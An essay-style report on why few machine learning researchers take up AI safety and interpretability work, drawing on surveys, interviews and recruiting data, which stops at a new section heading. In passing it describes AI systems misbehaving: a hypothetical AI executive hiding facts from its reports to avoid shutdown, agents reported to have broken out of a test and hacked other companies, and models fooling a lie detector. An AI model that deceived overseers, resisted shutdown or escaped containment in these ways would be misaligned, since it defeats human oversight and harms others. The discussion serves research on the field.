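Companies rarely disclose who gets promoted and why, so the evidence on credit inside them is mostly anecdotal. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that their comments were mostly about appearances. The employee said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told the site that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

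If this is typical, it is a problem for safety researchers at companies, because much of their work is finding faults in products, and companies have a reason to keep those faults quiet. But these accounts concern one company, and the person who described the review process was anonymous for fear of retaliation, so the story is hard to check. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects this would be harder now.

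Capabilities researchers also lose public credit when companies keep their best methods secret, perhaps more than safety researchers do. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* received particular praise from the NeurIPS committee for sharing results that only a group with industrial computing power could have produced, at a time when others share less. A safety researcher may be able to publish more freely than a capabilities researcher at the same company, but the capabilities researcher can at least point to the product. A safety researcher whose report on a fault is never released may have nothing to show a future employer.

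Companies sometimes publicise interpretability research as they would a product. In May 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in the company's model Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic amplified the feature and briefly let the public talk to the resulting chatbot, which steered almost any conversation towards the bridge. Few academic papers get a launch like that. One of the readers who replied to Transformer said that OpenAI had earlier promoted Olah's circuits work on its homepage, and that by 2021 more teams were applying the idea at a safety training programme the reader supported. The reader thought the publicity made the companies look safer than they were and gave the research more credit than its results deserved.

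The publicity a company gives its researchers' work depends on the company's priorities at the time. *Transformer* reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. A researcher whose reputation depends on one employer's publicity has more to lose from such a decision than one with a record of conference papers.

### Reputation among academics

Press coverage and lists of influential people, such as TIME's 2024 list, which included Olah, mostly reward a few people who are already well known. Professors' opinions probably matter more to a student choosing a topic, and those opinions seem to have changed. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit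 them to a religion. But she also said safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. If she is right, some of the complaints about recognition describe the field as it was when the people complaining started out.

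## Surveys of why people work in machine learning and how they rank safety

Krueger and Saphra described their colleagues from experience. Surveys cover far more people, and they only partly support the argument that researchers' motives explain why few work on safety. AI researchers tend to put interesting work and good colleagues ahead of social impact when they choose a job. But about seven in ten also want more safety research than there is now, and it is hard to tell from their answers why so few of them do it.

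### What AI researchers want from a job

The most relevant survey had no question about why people entered machine learning, which is what the argument from motives is about. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote to 2,325 people who had recently finished an AI-related doctorate at one of 20 leading American universities. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 254 (11%) replied. The closest question was why they had done their doctorate in the United States, and 82% of respondents gave the quality of the education as a top reason.

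The rest of the survey was mostly about jobs. One question asked how important several factors were to "what makes a job attractive". The top four were opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue one's research interests, and interesting technical challenges, each of which 64% to 70% of respondents called extremely important. About half called location, salary and social impact extremely important. By average rating, social impact was in the bottom group, along with family and access to computing power and data.

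These answers fit the prediction that curiosity ranks above usefulness, but they don't show that safety work puts people off. Safety and capabilities research both offer interesting technical challenges, and people who are free to pursue their interests will favour whatever already interests them. The low rating for computing power counts slightly against the view that the field consists of people who want to build bigger systems, although respondents answered three years before ChatGPT, when fewer projects needed so much of it. The demand for growth opportunities may be a bigger obstacle, because a small field has few senior posts.

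Aiken and colleagues also asked what had mattered most when respondents chose their first job after the doctorate, and let them pick up to five factors. Half or more picked each of the same four factors, and 63% picked location. Social impact did worse than it had in the question about attractive jobs. Only 42% of US citizens picked it, and international graduates picked it less often. The change of format may explain some of this, since the earlier question let respondents call every factor extremely important, but location did better under the five-factor limit. People seem to give social impact less weight when choosing a job than when considering what would make one attractive.

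Academics were overrepresented in the sample, making up 54% of respondents but only about 34% of similar graduates whose careers CSET had traced. Academics have turned down company salaries, so the results may overstate how much AI researchers in general care about intellectual freedom.

Other surveys rank motives differently, depending on whom they covered. *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (Axios, 2020) reports that when CSET asked 160 AI professionals about working for the Pentagon, the biggest attraction was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems". Less than a quarter felt negative about such work. If a hard problem can draw people to a customer as contentious as the Pentagon, it can probably also draw them to safety research, whatever they think of the safety movement.

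The technology company G42 surveyed 750 American AI professionals in late 2024. IT Brew (2025) reports that 70% called job security very important, 68% a competitive salary and 67% work-life balance. Many of these people were probably not researchers. But if researchers feel the same way, most people who prefer safety as a topic will still choose a permanent job in capabilities over a one-year safety fellowship.

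### What highly cited papers emphasise

How researchers justify their work in print may also indicate their motives. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) annotated 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers line by line, marking the reasons the authors gave for choosing the project, the qualities they praised in it, and any discussion of possible harm. Most sentences received several labels. For example, a claim that a method is faster and more accurate than its rivals would count towards both efficiency and performance.

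The team identified 59 values. The most common were performance, generalisation (working well on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing an early version of the study, reports that 87% of the papers valued performance. It also lists interpretability among the common values, but an author can praise a method for being easy to interpret without doing interpretability research.

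This roughly matches Hubinger's description of a field in which a paper succeeds by beating a record. It describes the past, because the papers all came out before ChatGPT, and safety still made up less than 1% of accepted papers at the main conferences when the study first appeared.

Even for that period, values in papers are indirect evidence of motives. Authors write to satisfy reviewers, and someone who took up machine learning to improve cancer diagnosis still has to report accuracy. Birhane and colleagues say that personal preference is only one of many social forces that shape the values of research. Because they chose highly cited papers, their results also partly reflect what other researchers like to cite. An author who doesn't mention harm may still care about it. Silva found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm, and the people who wrote them surely aren't all indifferent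 to it.

The emphasis on performance could also shape what researchers want. *Metaethical Perspectives* describes a feedback loop in which emphasis on performance measures steers later researchers towards the same goal. If so, students might start with varied motives and learn within a year or two which ones lead to accepted papers.

Later researchers have automated this kind of analysis. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers abstracts from several branches of computer science over time. It does not test whether particular values are associated with more citations, more funding or senior authorship, leaving that question for future work. An answer would show whether authors who stress understanding or social benefit are at a professional disadvantage.

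### How researchers rank safety

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The table gives the share of respondents who said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now. The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the percentages for 2016 and 2022 from its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The 2023 percentage comes from the news site DailyAI, and the 2024 percentage from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

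| Survey | Respondents | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

Between 2022 and 2024, safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose from 1.0% to 4.2%. Even after this growth, the share of respondents who wanted more safety research was slightly higher than before. Either they thought the growth was still far too small, or they approve of safety research in general, largely regardless of how much of it exists.

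AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the team invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' own 2023 survey was much larger, although it calls this one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The sample probably has too few people from frontier laboratories, whose choice between capabilities and safety matters most, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents.

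The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Collectively, they gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which is within the working lives of most current doctoral students. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead, the date was 2098, so neither date deserves much trust. When asked which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower.

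### Is 3% or 72% the right figure?

A larger survey seems at first to contradict these findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 AI researchers to a questionnaire sent out in the summer of 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

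O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts surveys are badly designed. They object to treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and to asking them for the probability of human extinction, which leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to criticism of the method by noting that everyone who completed the survey answered questions about extinction-like outcomes in two different forms, with similar results. This is a good answer to the worry that one odd wording produced the figure, but it doesn't address the objection that people who would never have raised extinction themselves will still give a number when asked.

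But the two surveys don't conflict, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The 3% figure is also a poor measure of support for safety research, most of which isn't about extinction. In the free-text answers, 3.8% of researchers worried most about models being black boxes, which interpretability addresses, and 4.0% about unreliable performance. Adding those who named existential risk or alignment and control brings the total to at most 15%, and possibly less because some answers received more than one label. Some of those who named malicious use would presumably also welcome work on making models harder to misuse.

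Both surveys had low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Their analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. People with strong views on AI risk, whatever those views are, are more likely to answer either survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

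More recent evidence comes from small samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff were. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping in what is apparently the same survey. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of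 error of nearly ten points either way, so the survey isn't good evidence that opinion has moved since 2024.

### Wanting more safety research without doing it

When 72% of researchers said they wanted more safety research, about 4% of papers at the main conferences were on the subject. Researchers can sincerely want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. Doubling safety's share to 8% would require only about four in a hundred researchers to move into the field, and the rest could support the change while continuing their current work.

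Still, some respondents probably express more support than they would act on. AI Impacts asked what society should prioritise, which commits the respondent to nothing, and the 138 language researchers in Mosbach's survey could likewise call interpretability important without committing to anything. The CSET survey suggests that good intentions influence people less when an actual job is at stake. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a November 2026 essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect AI to overtake people at all mental work before long, yet "seem to live their lives as before." The essay offers this only as an observation. Those colleagues might not mean what they say, or they might not know what they could usefully do about it.

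Some people may also stay out of safety research because they know little about it. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), on the website Intelligibberish, cites a survey by Field in which 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining power and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. People can do good work on robustness or red-teaming without ever meeting the term, so this result isn't enough to support the article's conclusion that most researchers haven't studied the question. It does suggest that many who say safety matters have only a vague idea of what some safety researchers do.

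The public-good argument predicts a gap between what researchers say about safety and what they work on, but the same gap would appear if they were being polite or could not find a job in safety. A better test would copy the method Sauermann and Roach used to put a price on publishing. A surveyor could offer machine learning researchers two hypothetical jobs at the same laboratory, one in safety and one in capabilities, and ask what difference in salary would make them equally attractive.

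The CSET data weakly suggest that the supply of jobs matters. Of the AI graduates surveyed, 34% were at least somewhat likely to consider working for a non-profit organisation, and non-profits do much of the specialist safety work. CSET had identified nearly 3,500 such graduates from just 20 universities. If the same share held for all of them, almost 1,200 would consider a non-profit job, about twice the estimated 600 people who worked full time on technical safety in 2025. Many people who would consider a job would not accept it, and most non-profits have nothing to do with AI safety. Even so, the minority who like such work may be large enough to staff the field.

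Fewer than one in five respondents had ever heard from a recruiter about a government or non-profit job, while most had heard from a company or a university. Aiken and colleagues couldn't say whether more recruitment would have made these jobs more popular. Non-profits may recruit less because they have few vacancies, in which case contacting more people wouldn't lead to more hires.

A simpler explanation is that many researchers think capabilities research does more good than harm. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% said the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. The same paper describes a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Someone who holds that view can support safety research and see no conflict in building more capable models for a living.

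### "Pacing the Frontier"

The clearest example of people holding both positions is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of frontier laboratories published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories that day, all of them at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. By 2 August there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

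The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents this as a demand to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it more cautiously as a request for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. Someone could support the request Nolan describes and still continue training larger models.

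The number of signatures suggests that concern extends well beyond the safety teams. Earlier in the year, Glass.ai had counted 373 full-time safety staff at four of the leading companies. If all of them signed, about 950 signatories would remain. That is only a rough estimate of how many signatories worked on something else, because Glass.ai may have missed many safety staff, and some signatories worked at Meta or at smaller laboratories that it did not cover.

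Signing took little courage at some of these companies, because their leaders publicly supported the letter's aims. Amodei signed it, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement from OpenAI endorsing its aims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same on a podcast: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter is therefore better evidence that employees hold these views than of how strongly they hold them.

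The signatories' position fits the public-good argument better than the general surveys do, because they wanted governments to coordinate and did not ask their own employers to stop first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the laboratories' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. An engineer might similarly reason that resigning would not slow anything down, since the company would hire someone else. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far their problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

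Some worried employees stay because they believe they are reducing the danger from inside. Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, told the non-profit Palisade Research that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks. Nanda can easily give this reason because he runs an interpretability team. An engineer who signed the letter but works on making models more capable would need a different one. Palisade's twelve published interviews lean heavily towards people from safety teams, so they offer less evidence about such engineers.

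## Interviews and testimony on declining safety and interpretability work

In early 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, explained the case for worrying about advanced AI to 97 AI researchers, one at a time. Gates asked more than half of them whether they would work on alignment. Most said no, and those who accepted the argument said no about as often as those who didn't. Critics of interpretability say they stay away because they don't expect the work to achieve much, a reason that none of the three common explanations covers.

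### Ninety-seven conversations

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the 97 researchers at random from NeurIPS and ICML submissions of 2021, and other people recommended the remaining five. About two thirds of the 97 worked at universities, 38 were doctoral students, and the median age was about 30, so many had yet to choose most of the topics they would work on. Random choice doesn't remove selection bias, because researchers who agree to spend up to an hour discussing the future of AI may well be more curious about it than those who ignore the invitation.

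Gates first asked when, if ever, AI would be able to replace people in every current job. Gates then presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, the alignment argument, the owners tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a precise mathematical objective, so the AI pursues something slightly different, which is dangerous if it is very capable. In the second, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it starts leaving awkward facts out of its reports. Gates asked whether each argument seemed valid, and later whether the interviewee would work on alignment.

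In the earlier interviews, Gates also asked people what motivated them in their work. The argument from motives depends on answers to this question, but only 22 people had answered it before Gates stopped asking.

An assistant labelled most of the answers, and Gates corrected some labels but did not check them all. Whoever labelled an answer could see what the person had said elsewhere. Anyone who accepted an argument at any point counted as accepting it, even if they rejected it at another. Of the 95 people who gave an opinion on the alignment argument, 55 accepted it at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both.

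### What they said about working on alignment

Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 35 were counted as saying no, 13 were potentially interested, three already worked on it, and four gave answers that fit none of these categories.

The figure of 35 overstates the number of refusals. It includes people who, when Gates asked about safety research on advanced AI, replied that they already worked on safety, by which they meant problems in current systems such as robustness or privacy. Only 30 people ever said no, so at least five of the 35 gave this reply instead. Under a broad definition, those five hadn't declined safety research.

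People who declined mostly felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit. Almost all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive.

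Citations and recognition aren't among the main reasons, although a request for incentives could cover either. Wanting to stay with one's own interests fits the argument that researchers choose work that interests them. But lacking the right skills makes it hard to switch fields in general. It would also keep a vision researcher out of robotics, so it explains little about why people decline safety work in particular.

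Many of the researchers also assumed that companies, governments or society at large were already dealing with the problem. This resembles the public-good argument, except that a free rider knows the work still needs doing, while these researchers thought others were doing it. Some of those who rejected the alignment argument expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or testing to catch it before release. Someone who believes that has no reason to specialise in safety, even if it pays well or brings many citations.

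In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) suspects that many people heard a narrower question than the one intended, perhaps whether they had enough freedom to take on a project close to their current research and related to alignment as they understood it. Some took alignment to mean ethics. Gates concludes that recruiters should offer concrete problems near a researcher's own field instead of general philosophical ideas.

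### Accepting the argument and still declining

If researchers avoided alignment mainly because they found the argument for it weak, those who accepted the argument should have been more willing to work on it. The table shows the number of people in each group, calculated from the published percentages, and omits two people who gave no opinion on the argument.

| Would they work on alignment? | Accepted the argument | Did not accept it |
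|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 9 |
| Potentially interested | 9 | 4 |
| Already working on it | 3 | 0 |
| No usable answer | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 55 | 40 |

Fifty people answered both questions. Of the 37 who accepted the argument, 25 (68%) said they were not willing to do the work, as did 9 of the 13 (69%) who didn't accept it. In this sample, accepting the argument did not predict willingness.

Thirteen people are too few to support much of a conclusion. One different answer among them would have moved their percentage by almost eight points. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is nearly 30 points, so the true gap could be large in either direction.

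A worse problem is that Gates didn't ask everyone the question. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended to skip it with those who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive. As a result, two thirds of those who accepted the alignment argument gave a usable answer, but only one third of those who didn't. The 13 sceptics who answered were probably the more sympathetic ones. If everyone without a usable answer would have said no, 12 of the 55 who accepted the argument (22%) would be interested or already at work, compared with 4 of the 40 who did not (10%). Gates also thinks that asking everyone would probably have shown a somewhat closer link between accepting the argument and being interested in the work.

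The labelling could also have hidden a link. People who wavered counted as accepting the argument, which makes the two groups more alike than they should be, and careless labels generally have the same effect. The lack of blinding is less of a worry because the study found no gap between the groups. An assistant who expected believers to be keener might have interpreted unclear answers that way, which would have produced a gap.

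Even with these caveats, persuading more researchers that alignment matters would probably bring only a minority of them into the field. Most of the people who accepted the argument still did not want to work on the problem, and even if all five or more of the present-day safety researchers were among them, about half of the 37 declined.

Expectations about the future seem to have mattered more. All 16 people who were interested in the work or already doing it thought advanced AI would arrive eventually, and people who expected it sooner were more interested. Only five people who consistently ruled it out answered, and none of them were interested.

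Interviewees who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and had a higher average h-index, a measure that combines how much people publish and how often others cite their work. Willingness to work on alignment showed no relationship with the h-index. These results don't support the idea that alignment appeals mainly to people on the edge of the profession. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two may be flukes.

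Even on the cautious reading, 13% (13 of 97) were interested in safety work, at a time when safety made up 1% of papers at the main conferences.

### Five months later

At the end of July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work.

Neither figure shows that people moved towards safety. The question about beliefs did not cover which way they had changed. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (60%), so some of those reporting one may only have found the interview interesting and come away with better-informed objections. All respondents were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. The new actions included projects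 and decisions, but few people described theirs, so it is hard to know how many concerned safety.

None of the 12 people who took action had said they were interested in working on alignment. A quarter of the people who had said no and replied to the follow-up reported a new action, compared with none of the 11 interested people who replied. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but it gives little support for using stated interest to predict behaviour. Gates was not convinced that any of the interested people would act.

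In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates warns other recruiters that established researchers have worked-out views and change them less readily than students do. Changing someone's mind takes a real dialogue, and the same words will not work on everyone. Gates also thought it helped to be friendly and to have some standing in the field. If so, the results partly reflect one interviewer's skill, and a lecture or leaflet would probably have had less effect.

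### What has changed since 2022

All the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, when almost a quarter of the researchers had never heard of AI safety and more than half had never heard of alignment. Some of their reasons for declining are now much weaker. Researchers who wanted to see the danger in current systems can read about language models that learn to fool a lie detector, or about the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026. Those who wanted a specific question can build on hundreds of new conference papers a year.

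Expectations have also shifted toward earlier dates. Of the 73 people who told Gates that advanced AI would arrive, only 32% mentioned a date within 50 years. By December 2024, the forecast in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds of arrival by 2042. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But if people who expect advanced AI sooner are still more interested in alignment, as they were in 2022, the same interviews would probably find more people willing to work on it today.

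The most common reason for declining has not changed. A researcher with a grant, a laboratory and ten years of experience in another subject still has as much to lose by switching. The rapid growth in safety papers suggests that many people have avoided this loss by applying skills they already had, for example to attacking and defending chatbots, roughly as Gates advised.

### One professor's route

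David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, let Gates publish his interview under his own name. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he describes a career that followed ideas he found beautiful. After reading a book on probability theory by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he came to believe that one set of rules could handle all reasoning under uncertainty. He found deep learning intellectually unsatisfying and took it up reluctantly, because it worked so well. He then settled on "a really fun niche" where a few people could make progress without a huge engineering effort.

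Asked what drove him, Duvenaud guessed that status came first, but admitted that people don't see their own motives clearly. He liked being a bit of a public figure and having nobody obviously above him. The people had also drawn him to the edge of AI safety. He called them "a surprisingly awesome group" and admired how honest they were with themselves. They were the movement's main appeal for him, though its reputation for oddness may repel some engineers.

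Duvenaud estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research and had almost nothing to show for it. He and his collaborators would identify a problem and demonstrate it in a toy setting, and by then it seemed too obvious to publish. One such problem concerned systems that learn what people want by watching them. If a driver crashes because he is distracted, the system may infer that he wanted to crash. Duvenaud gave up on papers like this halfway through. Nearly every time, somebody else wrote the same paper, and it turned out to be useful. He was a little ashamed of having stopped.

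No reviewer or hiring committee stood in his way. He judged his own work by how clever it felt, which supports the view that machine learning researchers value novelty over usefulness. He later thought he had judged it wrongly.

Duvenaud later took leave from Toronto to work at Anthropic, where he led a team that tested models for signs of misalignment. He also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), about how people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, a worry he had already described to Gates. He had tenure-track security, contacts in the field and years of thinking about the subject, so his move shows that changing direction is possible, but not that it is easy for a doctoral student.

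He also told Gates that he was afraid of the field growing much faster, because a subject that gains high status attracts people who care more about the status than about the results. He thought this had happened to statistics, and nobody can dismiss such people from a field once they have arrived. Anyone who shares this fear will see a shortage of recruits as partly protecting the field.

### Doubts about whether interpretability is worth doing

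Some researchers understand what interpretability is and why others value it, yet think it is a poor use of their time. They may be wrong, but their reason isn't dislike of the work or a lack of citations or credit.

The most basic doubt Potts meets is that nobody can meaningfully understand a good model, either because the best models are bound to be the least interpretable or because a faithful explanation becomes too complicated to help as the model grows. Potts answers that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter, since a system can be fully open to inspection and still have no short explanation.

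Potts tells people who think analysis is overrated that they should at least hope someone else works on it. This is sensible advice for a field, but it gives individuals no reason to do the work themselves.

Potts concedes that if his own livelihood depended on judging how dangerous a model was, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment. To win over more colleagues, he wants deeper theory, analysis of things people care about, and more cases where interpretability improves a model. He also wants the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He evidently thinks that the close link with safety puts some able people off, or at least leads them to judge the work by a standard it has not yet met.

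In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), who teaches courses on AI safety, criticizes interpretability research from a safety perspective. He reviews Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI and disagrees with most of them. His main objection is that another method would usually work better. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect the company to have found the deception mostly by questioning the model rather than examining its internals.

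He is most confident when criticising the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. Danger comes from how the parts work together and with the outside world, just as knowing which atoms a substance contains doesn't tell you whether it is poisonous. He adds that researchers usually explain a surprising behaviour only after someone has found it by ordinary testing.

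Segerie also fears that interpretability could do harm by giving companies a false sense of control or helping them build more capable models. He argues that once the research becomes really useful, it will be too dangerous to publish. A researcher who withheld successful work for this reason would lose papers, citations and public credit, which is a stronger disincentive than anything in the citation data.

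Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that Segerie's demand for a clear route to safety is the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie replied that choosing between research directions requires looking at the details of each. Both have a point. Ngo's examples are discoveries that turned out well, and plenty of fascinating research never became useful. But Segerie's standard would rule out much basic science at the stage when it most needs researchers.

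*Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* records a debate between Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, at a community meeting in September 2023. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends the field while granting that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt. Segerie later said that some of his claims were no longer correct and that he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating the overlapping features inside a network.

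He changed his mind in response to results, which suggests that his doubts were sincere. It also suggests a way to test this explanation against the others. If researchers stay away because they think the work is unproductive, a few clear successes should bring them in, even with no change in pay, prizes or citations. The growth of interpretability since 2023 is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with the field having become fashionable.

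People can also use doubts about a field to excuse a choice they made for other reasons. Duvenaud told Gates that a principled reason for using a method is an easy way to fool oneself, and that many academics have flimsy stories about why their own niche matters. A capabilities researcher who calls interpretability useless may have studied it carefully or may just prefer their current work. Potts reports the sceptics' opinions second-hand, so his essay can't show how many sceptics there are or which kind is more common.

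Segerie's essay is awkward evidence for a shortage of people, because he thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the organisation Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures describe people who had already chosen safety, and Segerie wanted them to move to other safety work, such as technical research that supports regulation, which would shrink interpretability but not the safety field as a whole.

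A newer dispute is about how to judge interpretability work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises a proposal that the field stop trying to understand models fully and instead measure its progress on practical safety tasks. One complaint in that discussion is that interpretability then has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, so studies survive by outperforming those methods rather than by explaining the most. This might make the field less attractive to researchers who want to understand models and more attractive to engineers who like measurable results.

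### Recruiting researchers by email

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that tried to bring experienced machine learning researchers and engineers into safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 of them, lasting 37 minutes on average. The staff explained the risks, suggested research close to the person's own field, and pointed out jobs and grants. Gates had recommended a similar approach after the interviews.

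Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. This low response rate is weak evidence that researchers decline safety work, because people ignore unexpected emails for many reasons and the emails offered a call about safety, not a job in it. More than half of the calls came from emails to researchers with papers at the main conferences. Arkose judged that 46% of these people knew nothing about AI safety beforehand and that another 25% had only a vague idea of it. It had looked for people who would benefit most from a call, so the profession as a whole was probably better informed. Still, many published researchers had apparently never considered safety work closely enough to reject it.

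Of those who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% said the call had sped up their involvement in safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 41% of everyone called are known to have reported this effect. Most of the reported effects were small. In Arkose's interim figures, based on 86 responses, 62% expected to get involved up to three months sooner and 14% between three and twelve months sooner. Three people (3.5%) expected a significant change of direction. People made these predictions just after a friendly conversation, and in Gates's interviews the people who expressed interest were not the ones who later acted.

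Arkose's staff often found it useful to tell researchers that safety was a serious field, that the main conferences published work on it and that funders paid for it. With professors, they often discussed grants that were open at the time. Recruiters wouldn't keep making these points if everyone already knew them, so doubts about legitimacy and money were probably still keeping some academics away in 2024 and 2025. This evidence supports the recognition argument better than most complaints from inside the field do, because it comes from conversations with people who had not yet joined. It also suggests that the doubts were partly out of date and that accurate information could remove some of them.

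Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. It had asked for at least $200,000, which it expected to pay for another year and between 300 and 800 more calls. Several funders said it fell just short of their standard, and most gave little or no explanation. They may have doubted that a slightly earlier start was worth the price, or worried that a clumsy approach could put senior researchers off for good.

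## Pay, vacancies and applications

Most of the researchers Gates and Arkose interviewed had not looked for work in safety. Applications are better evidence of willingness than interviews, because they take effort and can lead to a change of career. Unfilled posts would suggest that safety work is unattractive, whereas rejections of good applicants would suggest that places are scarce. Training programmes and funders do seem to reject good applicants, though probably far fewer than their acceptance rates suggest.

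### Applications and places

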